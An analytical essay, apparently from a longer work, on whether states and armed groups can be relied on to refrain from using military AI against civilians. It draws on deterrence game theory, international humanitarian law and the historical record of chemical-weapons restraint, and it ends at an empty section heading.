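# Can adversaries be relied on not to use military AI against civilians? Deterrence, norms and the evidence

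## What restraint means, and what is being predicted

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use to find, choose or attack targets, or to plan and direct operations. The United States had such planning software by the 1990s, but large-scale spending is recent. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Harvard Belfer Center, 2025) cites an estimate that the world's militaries doubled their spending on AI from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. The same tools could help a government or an armed group kill civilians in large numbers. Some analysts expect fear of retaliation, law or moral aversion to prevent this, as many people believe they have prevented the use of poison gas and nuclear weapons. Others expect an opponent to use any method that works.

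An actor shows restraint when it has a way to cause harm, could gain from using it, and does not use it. A militia without drones is not showing restraint when it launches none, and neither is a government that leaves a market alone when it would gain nothing from bombing it. The adversary is the state or armed group whose conduct someone is trying to predict. Calling it an adversary implies nothing about who is in the right, since every state is an adversary to some other side.

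### The technologies

*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) likens AI to electricity more than to nuclear weapons, because militaries build it into other things, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations and drones, rather than using it as a weapon in itself. Three applications matter most for civilians.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. It may combine satellite pictures, intercepted calls and drone footage, as the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel do.

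An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, explains how this works. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a class of targets. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. None of this requires AI, and a landmine fits the definition. Most autonomous weapons in service today attack missiles, radars or warships, usually where no civilians are present and with a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC worries that militaries are now widening both the kinds of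 target and the places of use. More than a dozen countries are developing highly capable autonomous weapons, according to *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in Issues in Science and Technology.

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a few people can direct many machines. The swarm may behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single drone, and if it is complex, a commander can at best estimate how likely it is to behave in a given way.

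These technologies could also spare civilians. The Belfer Center group describes systems that pause an attack if they detect people entering the strike area or the symbols on humanitarian sites. But software that can recognise civilians well enough to avoid them could also help someone who wants to find them. How it is used depends on its owner, so forecasting AI's effect on civilians requires predicting what owners will do.

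### Three ways of harming civilians

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, does not forbid every civilian death. It places three main duties on attackers:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects such as homes. This duty also rules out indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker aims at no specific military objective, or uses a weapon that nobody can aim at one or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.
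- **Proportionality.** Even against a genuine military target, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test looks forward, to what the attacker could foresee when deciding.
- **Precaution.** Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to check the target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

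AI could be involved in three different breaches of these duties. In civilian targeting, the attacker deliberately attacks civilians, for instance to terrorise a population or drive it out. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker uses force without directing it at a specific military target. The ICRC compares using an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot predict to firing blind, and gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Families fleeing in similar trucks would also trigger it.

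Loose targeting rules are harder to see from outside. The attacker does aim at fighters, or at people it takes for fighters, but accepts weak evidence about who they are and a high number of bystanders killed for each of them. Decision-support software does not create that tolerance, but it can multiply the effects by proposing targets quickly, which lets a command apply a lax standard many more times a day. The attacker may also sincerely believe, or at least claim, that each strike meets the proportionality test.

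Restraint can hold for one kind of harm to civilians and fail for another. A government might refuse to order a massacre but still approve strikes that kill a family to reach one junior fighter. An armed group might take pride in choosing military targets but attack them with crude drones that often miss. Someone who predicts that a state "will not turn AI on civilians" could therefore be right about deliberate targeting and badly wrong about how many civilians die.

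### What could hold an adversary back

Lonergan, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, describes deterrence as combining credible threats with assurances to prevent an unwanted act. The assurance matters as much as the threat, because an adversary that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty in response to the act. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, for example by defending a city well enough that few drones would get through.

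Strictly speaking, denial does not produce restraint, since an adversary that stays away because its attack would fail gives up nothing. A city with good defences therefore depends less on its enemy's character than a city that relies on law or the threat of retaliation.

Punishment also depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act. AI makes it harder to determine which individual is responsible, even when the state is known. A court might know which army's drone killed a family and still struggle to decide who committed the crime. The Belfer Center group argues that systems acting without human oversight put a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their decisions, and that unclear responsibility weakens the deterrent effect of legal punishment.

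Reciprocity means that each side keeps to a limit as long as the other does, and answers a breach in kind. Early laws of war relied on it openly. The Lieber Code, which the United States issued in 1863, justified humane treatment of prisoners partly by the hope of the same in return, as Bryan Peeler recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die*. The modern law of war, by contrast, binds each side whatever the enemy does, and the Geneva Conventions prohibit reprisals against civilians and prisoners of war. A state that obeys the law can therefore answer the killing of its civilians with sanctions, trials or attacks on military targets, but not by killing the other side's civilians.

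In practice, the older habit of reciprocity survives. Peeler's second essay, the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), distinguishes direct reciprocity, in which a state holds fire because its opponent did, from a looser kind, in which it keeps the rules to build a reputation and sustain a shared standard. Peeler adds that restraint can also serve a state strategically by bringing allies, legitimacy and a stronger claim to good treatment later. John McCain, a US senator and former prisoner of war, made a similar argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when others wanted to withhold Geneva protections from terrorist groups that offered none themselves.

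A norm is a shared expectation about what conduct is acceptable. A taboo is a norm so strong that people reject the forbidden act without weighing its costs and benefits. When the gains from an atrocity rise, a leader may start to consider it if only an ordinary norm forbids it, but not if a taboo does.

A massacre has usually needed many participants, some of whom might refuse or talk, and this can restrain even a leader without scruples. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that fully autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracies. But his main concern, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could run a drone army alone. If he is right, AI could remove this source of restraint.

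### The two forecasts

Hardly anyone predicts that no adversary will ever use AI against civilians, and the hopeful forecast is narrower. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, made a well-known version of it in reply to *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down individuals. An essay by the engineer Robert J. Marks, also titled *Slaughterbots* (Mind Matters, 2018), quotes the four assumptions that Scharre found in the film and rated between questionable and "completely fanciful": that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks.

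Only the assumption about governments concerns restraint, while the rest concern defences and capability. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) expected armed groups to launch more drone attacks, including larger and more autonomous ones, and doubted only that these would reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. He was optimistic largely because he thought such groups would be unable to carry out attacks on that scale.

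Others do consider restraint itself important. Marks suggests that mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other, might come to restrain AI weapons as well. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites apparent tacit restraint between rivals over neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons (CNAS, 2021). The ICRC cites treaties, such as the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before anyone had used the weapons widely. Yet the ICRC also predicts, in its 2026 appeal for a new treaty (*A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*), that armed groups and criminal organisations will use autonomous weapons unlawfully. Marks hedges too, writing that treaties are of use "only among the honorable".

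The opposite forecast is that adversaries will ignore any limit, so keeping limits oneself is a handicap. James Carlini, a technology strategist, makes the fullest case for this in International Policy Digest. He argues that those most likely to abuse AI are the least likely to accept rules, and that a side that keeps rules alone slows its own development, losing tempo and perhaps its power to deter. Adherence then "becomes a liability, not a virtue". People with influence over weapons programmes reason in a similar way. Palantir, an American company that sells data software to armed forces, claims in a manifesto that adversaries "will not pause" for debates over whether to build AI weapons (Fortune, 2026). According to the newspaper The Republic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he had come to see one AI company's ethical restrictions as an irrational obstacle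 when rivals such as China could field armed swarms.

Most of these statements concern building weapons. Carlini's own example is a narrow Chinese proposal to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which the United States and Russia did not join. That is evidence that great powers resist limits on their arsenals, but only weak evidence about whether they would attack civilians. Adversaries could build everything they can and still refrain from some uses, so both forecasts can be true. Lonergan's analysis is compatible with this, since she thinks deterring particular uses of military AI is more conceivable than deterring its development.

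The handicap argument also depends on a second premise, that the forbidden weapon or conduct would bring an advantage. A state may well lose fighting power by forgoing autonomous weapons, but forgoing attacks on civilians is a handicap only if those attacks would have gained it something. Whether they would is an empirical question.

Governments on every side have the same suspicion of one another. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). This is a game theory problem in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. An analyst in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* uses the same terms to describe the fear holding back both Beijing and Washington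 that the other side may free-ride or break its word. Such a prediction can be self-fulfilling in weapons programmes, because each government builds according to what it expects the other to build.

Engineering cannot settle the disagreement, because both forecasts are claims about what someone else will do. A forecaster's confidence is not evidence for either one. Scharre observed in CNAS (2018) that people who agree on what is technically feasible still disagree about how a technology will play out, for reasons that have as much to do with politics and institutions as with science.

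### What it would take to rely on restraint

The answer affects several decisions, including how much to spend on protecting civilians. Weaver, a computer-security researcher who writes that he fears "the slaughterbots are coming", wants governments to fund research now so that they can produce anti-drone systems quickly when the need arises. Scharre told Breaking Defense (2019) that people invest more in countermeasures as a threat grows. If so, defenses should improve in the long run, but they may not be ready for the first attack.

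Arms control requires less trust than its critics suppose. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its feasibility depends on whether states can be clear about the restraint they want, comply with it and verify one another's compliance, and on how many countries must take part. Even a partly successful agreement can reduce harm to civilians. A government considering a treaty therefore has to estimate how much it would lower the risk, and can sign even if it expects some cheating.

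Restraint also includes the limits a state sets on its own use of military AI. In the dispute behind Michael's complaint, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, according to SecurityWeek, because it considered today's systems too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons. That objection would apply whatever China did, so a forecast about China could not settle the dispute by itself.

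Relying on an adversary's restraint means going without a defence that one would want if one expected the restraint to fail. An adversary that usually holds back is not reliable enough for that. Suppose a defence costs C and would avert harm H if an attack came. On a simple reckoning, the defence is worth having whenever the chance of an attack is greater than C/H. If the harm would be a thousand times the cost, any chance above one in a thousand justifies the expense. An adversary that holds back nine times out of ten is still far too likely to attack for one to go without the defence.

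The standard gets stricter over longer periods and with more adversaries. If an adversary has a 99 per cent chance of holding back in any given year, the chance that it holds back for ten years in a row is about 90 per cent. With twenty such adversaries acting independently, the chance that all of them hold back for ten years is about 13 per cent. Real failures would probably cluster, since one unpunished attack may encourage the next. Clustering would make a decade with no attacks more likely, but it would also mean more attacks in a decade that had any.

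The same calculation does not justify a state dropping its own limits at the first sign of risk. An unnecessary shelter or jammer wastes money, but a state that loosens its targeting rules because it expects the worst of an enemy will kill some civilians whether or not its forecast is right. Those deaths belong in the cost term, C.

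## What theory predicts about deterrence and norms

Whether an adversary refrains from using military AI against civilians depends on what its leaders expect to gain and lose, and on whether they weigh gains and losses at all. Deterrence theory covers that calculation, and research on norms covers why people sometimes reject an atrocity they could get away with.

### What punishment requires

The threat of punishment deters a leader only if the victim of a violation is likely to notice it, identify who committed it, and be able and willing to punish it. The leader must also have something to lose.

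It can be difficult for a state even to detect that it has been attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) illustrates this with Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction for more than a year while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, bad engineering or local saboteurs. The paper also describes a case in which the victim misidentified the attacker. In 1998 the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, from which the attacks seemed to come. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

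A victim that knows who attacked may have no weapon that can reach them. If it has one, it may still hesitate, because retaliating could start a wider war that does more harm than the original attack. An adversary that foresees this hesitation will take the threat of retaliation less seriously. Such threats are also weaker against an armed group with no territory, which has little to target, than against a government with cities, an army and trade to lose.

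Retaliation requires the victim to detect a breach, identify the attacker and decide to respond, so the probabilities of these steps multiply. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones have, an attacker faces retaliation only about half the time.

### Restraint as a repeated game

In a simple model, two sides face each other in repeated rounds, and in each round a side either keeps a limit or breaks it. A side's payoff is T if it alone breaks the limit, R if both keep it and P if both break it, where T > R > P. Leaders give the next round a weight of δ relative to the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1. If one side breaks the limit, the the probability that the victim attributes the breach and responds is q. Once the victim responds, both sides break the limit from then on.

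A leader who keeps the limit gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ) in total. A leader who breaks it once gets T now. After that, there is a chance q of mutual use for good, worth P/(1−δ), and a chance 1−q that nobody answers and mutual restraint continues. Keeping the limit is at least as good if

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δ[qP + (1−q)R]/(1−δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T−R) / [(T−R) + q(R−P)]

Here T−R is the gain from cheating once, and R−P is the loss in each later round if restraint collapses. Take T=5, R=3 and P=1. If the victim always identifies and punishes a breach (q=1), restraint holds for any leader with a δ of at least 0.50. The threshold rises to 0.80 if the victim does so a quarter of the time, and to about 0.91 if it does so one time in ten. If the victim cannot hit back, the attacker loses nothing when restraint collapses, so R equals P. The threshold is then 1, and a leader who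 gives the future any less weight than the present will not hold back.

These payoffs are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real leader. The model also favors deterrence because it assumes permanent retaliation, the harshest penalty it allows. If the victim retaliated for one round and then forgave, the attacker would gain 2 now and lose 2 in the next round, so even perfect attribution would not deter an attacker with a δ below 1. A state that obeys the ban on reprisals against civilians also has fewer ways to impose that loss.

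Passing the threshold does not guarantee restraint. If each side's worst outcome is to hold back alone, and each expects the other to break the limit, both will break it, however patient they are.

### When the end of a war is in sight

A leader's δ reflects both patience and the chance of still being in power for the next round. Suppose a president would give next year 95 per cent of the weight of this one if sure of staying in power, but sees only an even chance of that. The president's δ is then about 0.48, too low for restraint in the example even with perfect attribution. A leader who expects to lose is dangerous because retaliation next year means little to someone who expects to be dead or in prison by then. If the forbidden weapon offers a last chance of avoiding defeat, T rises as well.

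Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, reaches a different conclusion from a formal model of the laws of war. Two states fight a series of battles, each of which moves them one step closer to total victory for the winner. Before each battle, a state can order its soldiers to commit violations, which improve its chance of winning but raise the costs of the war for both. In this model the temptation grows as a state nears victory, because the difference between winning and losing the next battle is greatest there. A state that is one battle from winning the war keeps an agreement only if

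(1−w)L ≥ rG − d

where w is its chance of winning the next battle if nobody commits violations, and L is what a collapse into mutual violations would cost it after a defeat. Violations raise its chance of winning by r. G is the gap between outright victory and having to fight on after a defeat with both sides committing violations, and d is what the state pays for its own violations. A strong state has a high w, so it will probably never face the retaliation. Morrow concludes that the stronger side is more likely to break such an agreement, other things being equal.

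The two arguments are compatible. Morrow's model includes states' concern with winning the war and with its costs, but not what happens to a leader personally after defeat. If a leader expects to be executed after losing, the losing side becomes dangerous too. Both the desperate loser and the confident winner doubt that a penalty will arrive in time to matter. On this reasoning, restraint should be most secure in a stalemate that both sides expect to last.

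### Several suspects and false alarms

Most states have more than one possible attacker, which weakens deterrence in a way the two-player game does not capture. Baliga and colleagues show that when one adversary becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, who can then attack at less risk. Suppose a victim has two equally likely suspects and no evidence to separate them. If one doubles its rate of attacks, its share of the suspicion rises from a half to two-thirds and the other's falls to a third. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence exploited this when it used North Korean internet addresses to attack computer systems during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already notorious for hacking, which made it a plausible suspect.

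Better attribution does not always improve deterrence. A government might retaliate only when it is at least 80 per cent sure who attacked, and its evidence might usually make it exactly 80 per cent sure. A sharper test might make it 99 per cent sure in half of these cases and only 61 per cent sure in the rest, so it would no longer retaliate for half of the attacks it used to answer. Baliga and colleagues find that the safest improvements either reduce false alarms or detect more attacks without making the attacker harder to identify.

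False alarms matter because they weaken the assurance that compliance will go unpunished. Let f be the chance, in each round, that a victim retaliates although the other side kept the limit. The condition for restraint becomes

δ ≥ (T−R) / [(1−f)(T−R) + (q−f)(R−P)]

With the same payoffs as before, the threshold for δ is 1/(1+q−2f). Once f reaches half of q, no δ below 1 is enough. So if a victim catches a quarter of real breaches but also wrongly retaliates in one out of eight quiet rounds, the other side loses its reason for restraint.

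Allies face this problem when they decide together. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models a coalition that owns its deterrent jointly and needs a rule for deciding when to retaliate. A rule that makes retaliation easy to trigger makes the deterrent more credible but raises the risk of escalation over a false alarm. In an illustrative case, four allies judge independently. Each recognises a real attack 70 per cent of the time and, when there is no attack, wrongly sees one 10 per cent of the time.

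| Votes needed to retaliate | Chance of answering a real attack | Chance of answering a false alarm | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99% | 34% | 0.77 |
| 2 of 4 | 92% | 5% | 0.55 |
| 3 of 4 | 65% | 0.4% | 0.61 |
| 4 of 4 | 24% | 0.01% | 0.81 |

A threat of retaliation that requires every ally's agreement is barely credible. Letting any single ally trigger retaliation produces so many mistakes that it deters little better, and it would start wars without cause.

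### Restraint without retaliation

The political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence in this calculating sense cannot by itself explain why states have refrained from using nuclear and chemical weapons, and that norms are a significant part of the explanation. One way to represent this in the game is that a norm can make the act itself less attractive, whereas retaliation works by making the future worse. If a leader would hate doing it enough, T falls below R, and the leader holds back even without fearing discovery or caring about the future. A taboo goes further, because the leader never makes the calculation.

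Norms can restrain soldiers most directly through personal conviction. Morrow includes conviction in a second model, which pairs soldiers from opposing armies at random. Each soldier has a personal cost of committing a violation, between 0 and 1, and those with high costs refrain even when they could profit. But fear of the enemy can overcome scruples. On Morrow's scale, mutual restraint is worth 0 to a soldier and mutual violation −1. If violating alone brings a gain of 0.2 before the personal cost, and being the only victim is worth −1.1, the equations have three solutions, in which 23 per cent of soldiers commit violations, 87 per cent do, or all do. The soldiers' personal costs are the same in all three, and only their expectations of the enemy differ. So a government that tells its troops that the enemy will show no restraint could bring about the violations it warns of.

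Reputation works through third parties. A state whose victim cannot hit back may still want allies, loans and arms deliveries, which other governments can withhold. The risk of losing them can restrain the state even when R equals P in its contest with the victim. This works only if outsiders can attribute the atrocity to the state and care more about it than about the state's oil or military help.

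Domestic opinion can restrain a leader who fears losing an election or the support of the army. This restraint depends on people finding out and disapproving, and a frightened public may want harsher methods. Some of the disapproval may also be insincere. Blair, Chu and Schwartz's *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* distinguishes people who sincerely hold the norm against these weapons from those who only profess it. People who only profess a norm have little reason to respect it in secret.

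Legal advice can stop an attack even without a foreign threat, because a commander who overrules a military lawyer's written objection to a target takes a personal risk and leaves a record for a later court. This works only if the lawyer sees the plan in time and has the standing to object.

Finally, an army may show restraint because it never prepared to use a weapon. If the government chose years earlier not to acquire it, commanders have no doctrine, training or stockpiles for it and cannot easily use it in an emergency.

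Researchers disagree about how much these mechanisms matter under pressure. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that fear of enemy reprisal, not international condemnation, restrains armies in wartime. They also find that an agreement's legal status has had little or no effect on its success, but they accept that internal norms can restrain states. When leaders faced both a threat and a norm, it is hard to tell which restrained them. Historians still argue about one such case, the non-use of gas on the battlefields of the Second World War.

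### Limits that both sides can see

Enemies in wartime can rarely negotiate a limit, so each has to guess which limits the other would accept. Schelling argued that they are most likely to settle on a limit that stands out to both. For example, two people who have to divide $100 without talking can succeed by each asking for half. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he applies this to chemical weapons. "No gas" is "simple and unambiguous", while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and under what circumstances.

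The same goes for an agreement to use less gas. Each side would count differently, and each small excess would seem too minor to justify ending the arrangement. In the game's terms, q is low for every small step. Either side can therefore end up using much more gas than agreed without committing a breach that the other feels bound to answer, whereas under "no gas" a single shell is a breach.

History gives this some support. Scharre and Lamberth find that outright bans have usually lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Early in the twentieth century, states tried to permit submarines and bombers while restricting their targets, but in wartime they came to attack the forbidden targets too. The United States and the Soviet Union did keep to complicated limits on missiles for years, but only two parties had to agree, and the limits applied to arsenals in peacetime.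 The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions look like simple bans, though their drafters put the compromises into the definitions.

The rules that protect civilians include both clear limits and limits of degree. A ban on deliberately massacring civilians is about as clear as "no gas". Proportionality is a matter of degree, and outsiders seldom know how many civilian deaths the commander expected. An army can raise the number of bystanders it will accept killing for each target from two to five, and later to ten, without crossing a visible line. So theory predicts that restraint will erode first in targeting rules, and that an enemy will find this erosion harder to respond to than a massacre.

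### How AI shifts the conditions

Attribution is the most obvious problem. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, point out that no country could expect to launch a nuclear attack anonymously, because of launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics. They fear that AI will make other attacks much harder to trace, including sophisticated cyberattacks and biological weapons that take effect slowly. Disinformation produced with AI could also hide who was responsible. Proposals for holding states to account have yet to solve this problem. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) offers a method for scoring a state's responsibility for an autonomous cyberattack, but it assumes that the attack has already been traced to that state, and leaves the standard of evidence to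 later work.

AI may also reduce an attacker's losses. Generous and colleagues suggest that governments could become readier to use force if machines did the fighting and few of their own people died. In the game, this raises T. If T rose from 5 to 7, the threshold with perfect attribution would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. AI could also make weapons cheaper, which would let more actors attack and, by adding suspects, make it harder to tell who was responsible.

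A large gap in capability could matter even more. If one side's AI let it disable the other's forces before they could respond, that side would have little to fear from mutual use, and R−P would shrink towards zero. Generous and colleagues worry that the United States could fall behind in this way, since even modest changes to its nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They suggest having a wide variety of ways to strike back, though they concede that this might lead to a destabilising arms race. A leader could also wrongly believe they had such an advantage. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warns that as military power comes to depend on software, governments may find it harder to judge who is stronger.

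Speed has mixed effects. If a victim can detect and respond to a breach within a month instead of a year, the attacker will give the expected penalty more weight. A leader who gives a penalty a year away half the weight of an immediate one would give a penalty a month away about 94 per cent. But fast operations leave less time to identify the culprit, and CNAS warns that combat could outpace human control, leaving leaders unable to manage escalation or end a war. Lonergan sees a similar trade-off in automated responses, which may make a threat more credible. If nobody can call off the response, an adversary that backs down has no assurance of being spared.

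Accidents with autonomous weapons raise the false-alarm rate f, because the other side may mistake them for deliberate attacks. A soldier at a tense border can understand an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but CNAS thought in 2021 that no machine could. Language models have since become much better at interpreting broad instructions, but an autonomous weapon may still do something its commander never intended. A government can also blame a deliberate attack on a malfunction. If the victim accepts such excuses, q falls, but rejecting them all raises f.

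AI also lacks the visible line that Schelling's argument requires. According to Scharre and Lamberth, "no AI" is a less clear rule than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI and armies use it for everything from maintenance to image analysis. They compare a total ban to a late-nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industrialisation. An army would also find it hard to remain unprepared to misuse AI, since the drones and targeting software it buys for lawful operations could be used for unlawful ones.

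Narrower limits are hard to verify. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors enforced a Cold War treaty that banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that many attempts at arms control fail because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance also exposes military secrets. Inspectors have to see more when military technology is harder to distinguish from civilian technology.

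This argument is strongest against limits on the technology itself. A limit on conduct, such as a ban on deliberate attacks on civilians, does not require anyone to define AI or inspect software. Investigators can examine the dead and the damage, as they would after any other attack. They would still struggle to tell a deliberate strike from an error, so AI makes limits on conduct less clear too, but does not erase them. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, states might also be able to set a clear limit on a particular use of AI if they can verify compliance.

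### How AI could strengthen restraint

AI could also help the side trying to deter an attack. CNAS allows that using AI for intelligence might make military power easier to judge and so prevent some wars caused by miscalculation. Lonergan likewise thinks better inferences about an adversary's capabilities and intentions would strengthen deterrence, provided the algorithms are reliable and their data are not badly biased. Software that matches drone parts, radio signals and satellite images could raise q, and a leader who knew this would have more reason to hold back.

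Governments may not tell adversaries enough about their AI systems to deter them. Wilner, Babb and Davis (2021), in *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence*, interviewed security officials and other experts in several countries and found that a secret detection system cannot deter people who don't know about it, but publicizing it helps adversaries evade it. When the European Union used AI to intercept people-smugglers in the Mediterranean, the smugglers sent out misleading mobile phone data to confuse the system. Wilner and colleagues treat such adaptation as a partial success because it takes effort, but it may also make the adversary more sophisticated.

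Defence avoids much of this difficulty. If AI helps a city shoot down most incoming drones, an attacker gains less, whoever it is. In the game, this lowers T. If T fell from 5 to 4, the threshold with a one-in-four chance of retaliation would drop from 0.80 to 0.67. Attackers will also use AI to get past defences, so it is unclear which side will gain more.

Precise targeting might remove one motive for large-scale killing. A commander who knows which street a fighter is in, but not which house, may shell the whole street, and would have no military reason to do so if he knew the house. That reasoning applies to armies for which civilian deaths are a by-product. A government that wants to terrorise a population or drive it out could use precise weapons to kill teachers, journalists and village leaders one at a time, perhaps with less outcry than a massacre would cause.

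## The record of chemical weapons

States have owned poison gas for more than a century and have usually left it unused, so its history offers a long test of deterrence and norms as rival explanations. If fear of retaliation in kind explains the restraint, states should use gas only on opponents who have none. If a norm explains it, they should often spare even opponents who cannot hit back. These are the main cases of use by states, including alleged ones:

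| Use | Could the victim answer in kind? | Were civilians the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, then the Allies, 1915–18 | Yes, within months | No, mainly soldiers |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Soldiers and civilians |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | Barely | Mainly soldiers |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1960s | No | Fighters and villages |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Not at first, and no firm evidence that Iran ever did | Mainly soldiers, but also the city of Sardasht |
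| Iraq against the Kurds, 1987–88 | No | Yes, notably at Halabja |
| Syria's government, 2013–18 | No | Yes, mostly in rebel-held areas |
| Russia in Ukraine since 2022 (mostly tear gas; Russia denies it) | Yes, with tear gas | No, soldiers |
| Sudan's army, 2024 (alleged; the army denies it) | Not as far as anyone knows | An enemy-held base and a refinery, where workers fell ill |

In every case in the table except the First World War and Ukraine, the victims had no real means of retaliating in kind, which fits deterrence. But the table leaves out the wars in which nobody used gas, and the argument for norms depends on those wars.

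### A ban that failed and a ban that lasted

Delegates to the Hague Conference of 1899 outlawed shells filled with asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one. Price and Tannenwald find that the delegates agreed largely because they did not expect the ban to matter. The ban applied only to wars between its parties and lapsed if a non-party joined the war.

In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. The ban on gas shells did not mention cylinders. Britain used chlorine that September, and both sides went on using gas until 1918. The prospect of retaliation had not deterred the first attack, and once both sides were using gas, neither could deter the other by threatening to start. Germany openly defended its use of gas, arguing that it was no crueller than tearing men apart with artillery.

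Price and Tannenwald trace the next ban partly to lobbying that backfired. After the war, the chemical industry and the military's gas specialists in the United States and Britain greatly exaggerated the power of gas, hoping to win tariffs and save their departments. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening claims, and support for a ban grew. Experts at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 advised against a total ban. They thought the only practical limit was to forbid gas attacks on cities and other large groups of noncombatants, as with high explosives. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on any first use instead.

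That treaty never took effect, but its clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of gas in war but lets states keep stocks. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to the protocol without the failed Hague ban, which let negotiators present each new text as a restatement of existing law. The experts had wanted the same kind of rule for gas as for explosives, but that rule did not stop states from attacking cities with explosives in the next war.

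### Opponents who had no gas

Italy had already joined the Geneva Protocol when it used mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers. Japan used gas on Chinese troops but not on the Western powers, as *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* (The National Interest, 2017) recounts. This is close to a controlled comparison, since the same army faced one enemy with hardly any gas and others with plenty.

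Even so, the comparison does not show which of the two explanations is right. From the start, governments had linked the ban to an idea of how "civilized" nations fight one another, and Italy excused its use of gas by claiming that Ethiopia was not such a nation. The peoples whom the great powers considered uncivilized also had no gas of their own, so deterrence and a norm with racial limits both predict that they would be the victims.

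Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s but not against Israel, a nuclear power, in 1973. Iraq caused some 50,000 chemical casualties in its war with Iran. Iran began a chemical programme in 1983 but, on the available evidence, never retaliated with chemical weapons. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed thousands of civilians. In 1991 Iraq used no gas on the battlefield against a coalition led by the United States, which had hinted at a nuclear response to unconventional weapons. The National Interest attributes this restraint to the threat. If so, a bluff may have been enough, because US officials had effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons, according to Price and Tannenwald.

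Deterrence explains the wars without gas less well. Price and Tannenwald list several in which an army did not use gas even though it had no reason to fear retaliation in kind, including the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Some of these cases are weaker than they look. The Soviet Union, which had chemical weapons, backed North Korea and North Vietnam. American forces in Vietnam used tear gas and herbicides, so their restraint covered only lethal gas. The United States also accused Soviet troops of using toxic agents in Afghanistan, which remains disputed. Since 1918, armies have used lethal gas on a large scale almost only against enemies who lacked it, but even a shorter list would show that they often spared such enemies.

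### Why the main powers held back in 1939–45

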